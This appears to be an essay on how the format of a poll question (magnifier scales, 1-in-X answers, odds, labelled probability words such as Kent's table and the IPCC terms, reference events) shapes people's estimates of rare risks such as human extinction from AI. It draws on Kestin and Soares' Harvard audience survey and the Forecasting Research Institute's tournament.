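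Estimates for rare events differed greatly between the scales. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on the linear scale and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. Estimates for likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, did not change. The linear scale evidently left people too little room to express how unlikely they thought rare events were. However, people's answers had a correlation of 0.55 with those they had given two weeks earlier, which suggests that the estimates were far from stable.

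Later experiments were less favourable to the magnifier scale. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, randomly assigned scales to two groups of undergraduates and surveyed patients with high blood pressure. The magnifier scale lowered estimates for likely events as well as unlikely ones, including patients' estimates of their own risk of a heart attack or stroke. In the largest of the three studies, with 463 students, the difference between the scales disappeared when the researchers supplied numerical information about the risks, but nobody has reliable figures to supply for extinction.

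The change of scale inside the magnifying glass can also mislead people. IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from a European drug-safety project, warns that a reduction from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 may look the same as one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The first reduction prevents ten times as many cases.

The two-step question magnifies the range between 0 and 1% only for people who have already given an answer in it, so it can't lower anyone else's answer. *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011) tested it by asking about catching swine flu and dying from it.

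The two-step question's weakness for catastrophe polls is that only people whose first answer is low enough get the follow-up. Among college graduates who gave the Forecasting Research Institute a percentage for extinction, the median answer was 5%, which is too high. If some of them said 5% only because it is a conventional way to express "very unlikely", they would not be asked the follow-up that could reveal this.

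### 1 in X and odds

The 1-in-X format needs no slider and no lowest value. A respondent can write 10,000,000 instead of counting the zeros in 0.00001%. The format also avoids the ambiguity of a typed "0.5", which could mean 0.5% or 50%. People already know the format from lotteries.

The 1-in-X format is awkward for people who think catastrophe is likely, because 95% is 1 in 1.05 and no whole-number X gives a probability between 50% and 100%. A pollster could let respondents state the chance of survival instead. Someone who believes extinction is 95% likely would then answer that humanity has a 1 in 20 chance of surviving.

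A more basic objection to the 1-in-X format is that a larger X means a smaller chance, which can confuse people. A widely used numeracy test, described on UBC Sauder's *Numeracy* page, asks which is the biggest risk of getting a disease: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. *Qualitative insights into the experience of teaching shared decision making* quotes a teacher of adults with low literacy who said learners had some difficulty comparing one out of 10 with one out of 100. If a frightened respondent writes a huge X to express a huge risk, the data can't distinguish that answer from a sceptic's. The magnifier scale's developers found that the 1-in-X format did worse than the other three on validity, reliability and usability, and concluded that people find it very difficult to use. Half of their participants were university staff and students.

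The format also affects how large a probability feels. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) cite many experiments in which people judged "1 in 20" to be more likely than "5 in 100". In their own studies, they gave people £1 and let them choose between losing 5 pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people chose the lottery when its risk was described as 1 in 20. The effect disappeared when the certain loss was 7 pence, which made the lottery clearly the better deal.

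These participants read a probability that someone else had written, and the bias may reverse when people write their own. If 1 in 20 feels more threatening than 5%, a person looking for a number to match a feeling may settle on a lower one, such as 1 in 50. Slovic and colleagues similarly found that clinicians gave lower estimates on frequency scales, such as the number of patients out of 100, than on probability scales, but considered a patient more dangerous when the same likelihood was expressed as a frequency. The avalanche researchers also found that frequency answers were sometimes lower than percentages.

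Some people would rather ask for odds. After the 2014 LessWrong survey, one reader suggested asking half of the next survey's respondents for probabilities and the other half for odds, and comparing the answers. This was a good suggestion, but the replies showed that odds can confuse even people with a strong interest in probability. Odds of 5 to 3 against are 3/5 as a ratio, which corresponds to a probability of 3/8, and readers argued at length about whether odds can exceed 1, which they can. Another participant preferred log-odds in principle but thought people were bad at handling both very large numbers and very fine decimals.

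*The Improbability Scale* proposes the simpler measure −log10(*p*), which turns most probabilities of interest into numbers between 0 and 10. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4 and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. A 5% chance of extinction would score 1.3. The numbers are easy to remember, but higher scores mean smaller chances, so people can misread them just as they can misread 1-in-X answers.

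### Reaching a small number in steps

A reader who commented on Morris's post suggested asking for the order of magnitude before the number. Respondents would first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then give a number within it. People who can't say whether a risk is 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 4,000 may still have a view on whether it is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. But the ranges have to stop somewhere, and the lowest one offered could suggest an answer in the same way as *m*.

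The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% from any biological cause and 0.8% from a natural pandemic would see that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could change either number.

Karger and colleagues want to reduce the need to estimate tiny probabilities. They propose diagrams that split a catastrophe into a chain of conditional events. If a forecaster thinks a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of appearing, a 20% chance of escaping control if it appears and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it escapes, the product is 0.1%, but the forecaster has not had to judge any probability below 5%. With another of their tools, forecasters estimate the outcome at a fixed probability, such as the number of deaths that has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of occurring. They also want forecasters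 to practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before they tackle real risks.

### Comparing a catastrophe with known chances

Few people have an intuitive sense of how small a 1 in 300,000 chance is. Morris describes a method in which people make comparisons instead of giving numbers. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as brightness and weight. A pollster names a reference event, such as a lightning strike, and asks whether the catastrophe is more or less likely. Seven reference events spaced from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million would divide the scale into eight ranges, and three well-chosen comparisons would place a respondent in one of them.

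The pollster has to decide whether to reveal the probabilities of the reference events. If they stay hidden, the result depends on what respondents know about them. Someone who wrongly thinks that lightning kills 1 person in 1,000 may judge extinction less likely than that and still believe its chance is 1 in 5,000, but the analyst would record a belief below 1 in 300,000. The wording of the reference event also matters, because the chance of being struck by lightning this year differs from the chance of dying from a strike over a lifetime. The reader who suggested orders of magnitude considered it an advantage that the method doesn't depend on such knowledge.

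Showing the numbers solves this problem but can anchor people's answers. Before college graduates filled in "1 in X", the Forecasting Research Institute showed them a list that included a coin toss, death by lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. A participant in an online discussion of the results suggested trying a list whose rarest event was a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. The two lists could shift answers in different directions even if both were accurate.

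Pollsters could measure this effect by giving randomly assigned groups different lists, or by starting the comparisons at different reference events. If people who start at 1 in 100 give much higher probabilities than people who start at 1 in a million, the starting point affected their answers.

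## The case for probability words and labelled options

In everyday conversation, people usually describe chances in words, such as calling a promotion likely or a war possible, and a poll can let them answer in the same way. Respondents then don't have to invent a figure, convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage or place their belief on a logarithmic slider. This should particularly help people with low numeracy. Kestin and Soares offered a list of options because they wanted their question to be easy for a general audience to complete.

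Words also avoid false precision. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives this as the reason analysts write "likely" instead of, say, 55%. Most of their judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and readers might take a number to be more exact than it is. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) criticise a 2008 survey for putting the chance of human extinction this century at 19%, because they think most such risks can be estimated only to an order of magnitude at best. Friedman and colleagues' data partly support this view, since most people's forecasts lost little accuracy when rounded into the seven official US ranges.

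"Likely" means different things to different people, but supporters of probability words argue that a standard table can set the meaning of each word. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have worked on such tables for decades, and pollsters can learn from their experience.

### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80% (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*).

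The board members had agreed on a phrase even though their probabilities differed by a factor of four, and they found out only because someone asked for numbers. A poll that offers only words could hide disagreement in the same way. If 60% of respondents call extinction "possible", they may agree only that the chance isn't zero.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to tie phrases to odds. They first collected 11 phrases and gave each a number, but soon concluded that the intelligence couldn't justify such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels between impossibility and certainty.

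| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The table has no phrase for a 15% chance or for a 1 in 1,000 chance, since its lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", stops at 2%. Kent knew that people say "remotely possible" for very low odds, but he disliked the expression. He wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

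Pollsters could borrow the idea of a separate word for events whose probability can't be estimated. A respondent who has no idea whether AI will cause human extinction could choose "possible, but I can't estimate the chance", and would have less reason to pick an option in the middle of the list. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes a similar distinction. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

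Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the table. They thought that a writer on such uncertain matters could convey only a general impression, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Kent granted them one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully defined meaning. The same must be true of many poll respondents, because a pollster can't make them read the definitions printed at the top of a questionnaire.

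Kent gave up on getting every agency to adopt the table, but Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency later printed it inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976, the agency also added percentages to some of its reports as a trial, then asked 750 readers what they thought. Only 128 replied, but most favoured the percentages, and in July the agency began attaching them to every major judgment in one of its main series of reports.

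The trial is some evidence against the claim that people naturally prefer words, although the readers who replied may have been unusually keen on numbers. Analysts may prefer to use words while their readers prefer numbers. A 1975 CIA handbook, which Marchio quotes, says it was relatively easy to get analysts to switch to numerical assessments, so their preference for words may not be very strong.

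### What readers take the words to mean

A standard table will work best if it matches what people already mean by the words. Wark surveyed these meanings in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same 1964 journal issue as Kent's essay. He sent a list of 41 expressions to US intelligence offices and a shorter version to policy staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each expression, people chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, or marked it as not applicable. He received answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers.

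Wark counted an expression as agreed on if at least 70% of answers were within 10 points of the most common answer. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this standard. The table shows how the analysts interpreted some of those 16, along with two that did not meet it.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
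| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

This is fairly encouraging for the use of a vocabulary limited to words like "probably" and "unlikely". People also gave similar answers when Wark put some of the expressions into sentences from real intelligence reports, with the names changed. Only one of the 303 respondents thought that no number suited any of the expressions. But analysts still disagreed about "serious possibility" 13 years after the Yugoslavia estimate, and their answers had two separate peaks. Policy officers also tended to give lower numbers than analysts. For example, their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with 90% among the analysts.

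Wark ran the survey informally, and he worried that supervisors' attitudes or discussions within an office might have influenced the answers. The lack of options between 0 and 10% is a bigger limitation for studying catastrophes. A reader who thought "some slight chance" meant 1 in 1,000 had to choose 0 or 10%, so the survey can't show whether any English phrase reliably means a very small probability. Only three of the 16 agreed expressions, "probably not", "unlikely" and "some slight chance", referred to chances below 50%.

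The respondents were also professionals who read and wrote such phrases for a living. Members of the public probably agree less. Mandel and Irwin's experiment found that people misunderstand words more often than numbers, which gives little reason to doubt this.

The meaning of a probability word may also depend on the event it describes. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that readers may adjust their interpretation of likelihood words according to how serious they think the consequences are. The adjustment could go in either direction. Someone who reads that a deadly pandemic is "unlikely" may assume a fairly high probability because they think nobody would mention a negligible danger. Someone else may assume a low one because they expect people to exaggerate deadly threats. A table based on everyday uses of "unlikely" might therefore not fit a question about extinction.

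Severity can also affect which word a person chooses. Kent noticed this when considering how to report a 30% chance that something important was true. His own table called for "improbable" or "unlikely", but he thought this would sound much more dismissive than the writer intended. A poll respondent who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die may also find it strange to call this "unlikely" and choose a more alarming word. Another respondent with the same belief may take the label literally, so their answers would differ because they describe a 10% chance of disaster differently.

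### Three official vocabularies

The main official tables in use today are more elaborate than Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the terms for US intelligence reports in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which offers two interchangeable sets, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". The UK government publishes a "Probability Yardstick" for British analysts. The IPCC kept the scale from its fifth round of climate reports for its sixth. The table lists each vocabulary from the lowest term to the highest, with the "likely" set for the US.

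| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
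| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

None of these vocabularies has separate terms for a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and a 1 in 10 million chance. The lowest US term starts at 1%, so an analyst who follows the table strictly has no word for either. The lowest British term starts just above zero and the lowest IPCC term starts at zero, so each covers both probabilities. The IPCC sometimes adds "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%, but that range also includes both.

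The tables also differ. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in a US intelligence report, a "realistic possibility" in a British one and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. If a poll offers words without numbers, respondents have to guess which convention applies, and most won't know that any convention exists. Printing the ranges next to the words seems clearly better.

A pollster couldn't use one of the official lists unchanged, though. The IPCC ranges overlap, so a respondent who puts the chance at 0.5% could correctly tick "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges leave gaps, with no term for 7% or for exactly 50%. The gaps are fine for analysts who want to avoid arguing over small differences, but a respondent whose answer falls in one needs an option to tick.

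It is also unclear how closely analysts follow the tables. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the official framework. The analyst found seven ranges too restrictive and suggests four. Broader ranges might suit forecasts of elections or peace talks, but they would probably work worse for human extinction, because the lowest range would have to cover even more probabilities.

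The IPCC itself prefers numbers to words when its authors have enough information. In that case, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise them to give a full probability distribution or a numerical range, without the standard terms. They particularly encourage numbers for unlikely outcomes with large or irreversible effects. A defender of words could reply that people who answer questions about AI and extinction don't have enough information, which is when the IPCC uses words. That reply is fair if respondents are expected to distinguish 3% from 4%, but less convincing if they only need to distinguish 3% from 1 in a million.

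### Adding ranges for rare events

A list of options can distinguish between probabilities below 5%, and even below 1%. The UK government compares possible disasters in its National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, the register has five levels of likelihood, and the bottom three are 1–5%, 0.2–1% and below 0.2%. All three would be a "remote chance" in a British intelligence report.

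On the UK government's scale, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million both fall into the lowest level. The government limits this problem by leaving out very unlikely events. A risk generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included in the national security risk assessment, according to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Planners can reasonably ignore risks below some threshold, but a pollster who did so would discard the answers of the most sceptical respondents.

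A pollster would need five more ranges to separate beliefs between 1% and 1 in 10 million by order of magnitude. It would be hard to find five phrases that everyone would put in the same order. It is unclear, for example, whether a "remote" chance is larger or smaller than an "exceptionally unlikely" one. Respondents would have to rely almost entirely on the numbers, so the format would be close to a list of 1-in-X answers with words attached.

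Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a colour scale modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids. Their scale has six levels, from white through green, yellow, orange and red to purple, and is based mainly on the probability that a hazard will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They recommend probability ranges that each span two orders of magnitude, which would put 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million two levels apart.

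Turchin and Denkenberger rate asteroids green. Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming are yellow, while full-scale nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology are orange. AI is red. The scale also covers disasters that fall short of extinction, based on how likely they are to lead to it. They assume this chance is at least 1% for a global catastrophe and about 10% for a collapse of civilisation, so a hazard with a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe would count as having at least a 0.1% chance of causing extinction.

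Turchin and Denkenberger defend the wide ranges by arguing that the right response rarely depends on the exact probability. If astronomers found an asteroid that might hit Earth, governments should do much the same thing whether the chance of impact was 5% or 25%. This seems right for the asteroid, but a range that spans two orders of magnitude can run from 1% to 100%, and people who put the risk from AI at 2% and 90% are likely to want very different policies. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that expert opinion on AI runs from "impossible" to "inevitable".

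The scale was designed to communicate risks, and a pollster would need to change it before using it to collect beliefs. A hazard's colour can reflect its severity and other considerations as well as its probability. If one respondent chose red because extinction seemed likely and another because it would be so terrible, the pollster would learn little from their matching answers about whether they agreed on the probability. Ranges defined by orders of magnitude could still work in a poll if the pollster printed the numbers and left severity out.

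### Seven labelled options at a Harvard talk

Kestin and Soares used the more familiar kind of list when they surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 completed a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people.

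These were the seven options for the question about extinction or disempowerment, with the midpoint that Kestin and Soares used for each.

| Range | Label | Coded as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
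| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

The median respondent chose 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, but those numbers are the midpoints of the two ranges, and the true median could have moved only from 59% to 61%. The mean, which they also calculated from midpoints, rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same option both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

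The coding is crudest for the lowest probabilities. If the talk had raised someone's estimate from 1 in 10 million to 4%, a 400,000-fold increase, the survey would have recorded no change. It would have recorded a move from 4.9% to 5.1% as a rise of 10 percentage points.

Many people think in round numbers, and several of the most natural ones lie on the boundaries between ranges. Someone who believed the chance was 20% could have chosen the second or third option, and their answer would have been counted as 12.5% or 30%. Someone who believed it was exactly 5% belonged in the second range, so their answer would have been counted as 12.5%.

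Some of the labels also fit their ranges poorly. A 55% chance is "more likely than not", but that label belongs to 60–80%. "Possible but unlikely" covers 20–40%, which might suggest that the smaller chances above it in the list aren't possible. "Roughly a coin flip" may attract people who have no idea, much like the phrase "fifty-fifty". When the words and the numbers point to different options, an analyst can't tell which a respondent followed. Pollsters could find out by randomly showing some people only the ranges, some only the labels and some both.

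Kestin and Soares asked people separately how confident they were in their answers. Before the event, only 17% were "very" or "completely" confident. Official vocabularies also separate likelihood from confidence, and ODNI forbids analysts to state both in one sentence. Pollsters could easily add a confidence question. If most people who chose the coin flip also described their answer as a pure guess, the pollster would have good reason not to read it as a belief in a 50% chance.

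Midpoint coding can explain only part of the gap between this audience and the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, whose mean answer was 16.2%. No range was more than 20 points wide, so a midpoint can't be more than 10 points from the belief it stands for. Even if every attendee's belief had been at the bottom of the chosen range, the audience's mean would still have been above 40%. The median researcher's answer of 5% would have been coded as 12.5% on this list, still far below 50%.

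The options could have had a larger effect if they changed which range people chose, which the survey can't rule out. But the other differences between the two polls, including the years of AI progress between them, could easily produce a large gap. The attendees had chosen to come to an event advertised mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Only ten of the 89 described their familiarity with the arguments as "expert level", and about half worked outside academia. Researchers may know more about the technical problems, but people who expect AI to be disastrous may be less likely to make a career of it. The attendees were also told to assume "largely unimpeded" development, which excludes futures in which governments intervene and probably raised their answers.

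Comparing the audience's answers before and after the event avoids these problems, because the same people answered the same question with the same options. The list of options can't explain why 29 people chose a higher range afterwards and only six chose a lower one. But some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. People who had heard only a little about the arguments before the event moved most often. Nine of those 15 moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody moved up and two moved down.

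Labelled options therefore seem adequate for finding out whether a talk made an audience more worried, at least if most people start well above 5%. They would work poorly for sceptics, whose beliefs could change a great deal without leaving the lowest range. A pollster could split that range into smaller ones, but adding more small probabilities to the list might lead some other respondents to choose lower answers.

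## Does the format create the answer?

Slovic and Monahan's participants lowered their average answer by a factor of less than four when the scale offered more small probabilities. College graduates whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed alongside its 2022 tournament lowered theirs by a factor of several hundred thousand. The survey is strong evidence that many members of the public have no settled number in mind, but much weaker evidence about which part of the question changed their answers. It didn't test experts, though some readers have concluded that experts' answers about extinction may depend just as much on the format.

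### One sample, two surveys

The institute wanted to compare ordinary people with the tournament's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so it recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. The graduates first gave percentages for some of the risks in the tournament. The institute later gave the same people a list of ten events of known probability and asked for the X in "1 in X". The table shows the median answers about extinction by 2100.

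| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Graduates, percentage | Graduates, 1 in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalled wondering whether the institute had learned anything from the superforecasters and experts, because the graduates, who were random people on the internet, had given percentages between those of the two groups. When the graduates answered in the form "1 in X" instead, their median probability of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 and their median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of 600,000. Their estimates for catastrophes short of extinction were also much lower.

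The list of reference events included death by lightning, which has a lifetime chance of 1 in 300,000. The graduates' first median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15,000 times that figure, and their second was one-fiftieth of it.

Neither median looks like a belief that people had thought through, and it would be hard to defend both. If the risk for 2022 to 2100 stayed the same in every later period of that length, humanity would last about another 1,500 years on average at 5% per period. At 1 in 15 million, it would last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed.

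The relative size of the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they filled in "1 in X". The patients also ranked almost the same on Slovic and Monahan's two scales. The graduates may have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had no stable sense of how large any of them is.

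The usual margins of error don't show how much the results might change if the same people answered in another format. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the tournament's 95% confidence intervals for the medians looked narrow. For total extinction risk, the upper bound was only two to five times the lower bound, depending on the group. Those intervals show only how much a median might have varied if the institute had drawn a different sample of similar people.

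### Three changes at once

The graduates who filled in "1 in X" used a different number format, saw a list of reference events and were answering for the second time. The institute would have needed results for all four combinations in this table to separate the effect of the format from that of the list, but the published medians cover only two.

| | No reference events | Ten reference events |
|---|---|---|
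| Percentage | 5% | Missing |
| 1 in X | Missing | 1 in 15 million |

Another group would have to answer the plain percentage question twice, to show how far people lower their estimates just because someone asks again.

The notation alone could plausibly change the answers a lot. A participant in the same discussion argued that people mostly see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds used for rare events such as winning the lottery. To this participant, 0.1% feels like a low estimate of the chance of extinction, while the same estimate written as 1 in 1,000 feels high. If so, somebody who thinks that AI could conceivably kill everyone but almost certainly won't may answer 2% in one format and 1 in a million in the other, because both numbers sound suitably small.

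Rounding can't be the whole explanation. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million and rounded to whole percentages would type 0, or perhaps 1 to avoid saying "impossible". If the typical graduate believed the low figure all along, their answer of 5% was too high even allowing for rounding.

There is some separate evidence that people give lower answers when they have more room for small numbers. The magnifier scale lowered the median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets by three orders of magnitude, while the median estimate for extinction in the institute's survey fell by nearly six.

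Another participant in the discussion expected the reference events to matter more than the notation, and offered a small bet on it. They proposed showing the same rare events as percentages, such as "0.0003%" for the chance of dying from lightning and "0.00001%" for the chance that a newborn becomes US president. This is a good design because it would help fill the top right cell of the table. If people still typed 5% after reading that list, the notation would be the main cause of the fall, but if they typed something close to 0.00001%, the main cause would be the list.

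Even then, it would be unclear whether people had learned from the list or anchored on it. Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that seeing a few known probabilities might teach them. He tried this on Rodriguez by asking her for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed lower than 1 in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

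Simple anchoring would have pulled Rodriguez's answer towards 1 in 300,000, but she went well past that figure because she knew enough about allergies and lightning to compare them. The lightning figure seems less useful for estimating the risk of extinction, since the two have almost nothing in common. Karger also warned that one success doesn't show that reference events help on average.

Being asked again probably explains less. A list full of tiny probabilities might lead people to suspect that the researchers considered their earlier answers too high, and some may have obliged. Others may simply have thought harder. But people who answer the same question twice tend to drift in both directions, and ordinary drift wouldn't push the median down by a factor of 750,000. Going back to the same sample also had an advantage, because a difference between two groups of people can't explain the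 fall. (If many of the 912 didn't return, the people who did might have differed from the rest, though hardly by enough to matter here.)

### When people choose the lowest number on the list

To check how much the answers depended on the list, the institute ran another follow-up with the least likely reference events removed. Several respondents then gave the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez that these people might be very badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say they think the risk is very low. He wasn't sure how to treat them.

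Someone who copies the last number on the list may mean "as low as possible", because they sincerely believe that extinction is less likely than anything listed. If so, their answer is an upper limit. If the list stopped at 1 in 300,000, an analyst should record "at most 1 in 300,000" and shouldn't be surprised when a longer list produces a smaller number, since both answers are consistent with the same belief.

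However, the blank, unlike a slider, had no upper limit, so these respondents could have written a larger X than any they had seen. The charitable reading is also hard to reconcile with the earlier percentages. A person who has always thought extinction less likely than a given baby growing up to be president should not have typed 5%.

The other possibility is that they held no numerical belief, only a feeling that extinction was very unlikely, and chose a nearby number to express it. 5% and 1 in 15 million would then express the same feeling. This fits the two 1-in-X medians, which were only 1.5 and 3 times smaller than a figure on the original list, the 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president. It also fits Slovic and Monahan's finding that participants started calling patients dangerous at about the same position on both scales.

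This second reading seems more likely for most respondents, but Karger said only that "several" chose the lowest number, and some of them may well have meant it as a limit. A list that went down to 1 in 10 billion would help distinguish the two groups. People with a real belief somewhere below 1 in 10 million should choose a number near it, while people who only want the smallest number available should choose 1 in 10 billion.

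On either reading, 1 in 15 million isn't the public's estimate of the chance of extinction. The fact that it came from a more elaborate question isn't a good reason to discard the 5% in its favor.

It's also unclear what a government should do with two such numbers. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the view of some advocates of the precautionary principle that, if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. A reader of the post replied that people who mean 0.000001% are probably much more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse. If so, this rule would make governments systematically too cautious.

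The larger number also dominates a weighted average, though less crudely. An analyst who gives the graduates' 5% a one in ten chance of being about right, and otherwise accepts 1 in 15 million, ends up with 0.5%, almost all of it from the 5% answer. To get the average down to 1 in a million, the analyst would have to give the 5% answer a weight of less than 1 in 50,000. The survey doesn't justify that much confidence in the 1-in-X answers, though it gives reason to doubt that the 5% deserves even a one in ten weight as evidence about the world.

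### The case against the experts' percentages

The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave percentages roughly the same size as the graduates'. Critics argue that people in all three groups may have started with the opinion that extinction by AI is extremely unlikely but not impossible, then picked a percentage that sounded low because the question asked for one. An analyst would then be reporting 3%, for example, as though the person had worked it out. One critic adds that stating a percentage may anchor people to it, which would make it hard for them to change their minds later.

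Karger partly shares the worry. Respondents had given roughly the same percentages as the specialists, then reduced them sharply after seeing a few reference events, and he said this should give people pause. He also told a story about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards the lower side, then answered maybe 15%.

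Karger takes this as showing how a very intelligent person can be miscalibrated about small probabilities. It's a good illustration, but Khan may have meant 15% literally. Among people who often hear figures of 50% or more, 15% would be optimistic.

The argument also relies on a weak inference, because two groups can give the same number for different reasons. A passer-by and a structural engineer might both say that a bridge has a 5% chance of needing repairs this year, but only the passer-by's answer would change greatly if the question were slightly different. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point in the discussion of the results. The employee admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought the format had probably influenced tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already considered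 the topics and formed views, and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

The critic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but asked how much smaller. If the estimates fell by three orders of magnitude for superforecasters and four for experts, both shifts would still be smaller than the graduates'. Yet the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, making the experts look slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Nobody has measured shifts of this size in either group, but the example shows why being less affected than the public isn't very reassuring.

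The tournament offers some support for the employee's reply. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The domain experts' median for nuclear war was 0.55%, so both groups were willing to go below 1%. A typical superforecaster who thought AI about as unlikely to cause extinction as an engineered pandemic could have said 0.01%, but the median for AI was 38 times as high. This makes it hard to believe that they were all just looking for the smallest percentage that felt natural. The overall level could still be wrong, because the graduates also kept the ratio between their two answers fairly steady while both answers fell enormously.

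Consistent answers across formats would show that experts know what they want to say, but not that they have good reasons for it. In the tournament, Karger watched some experts defend a forecast by saying they had based it on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk. A superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where people discuss such estimates a great deal, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An expert who remembers a published figure of 10% can easily write it as "1 in 10" when the format changes. A pollster would then see no format effect, even though the expert had never worked out the number.

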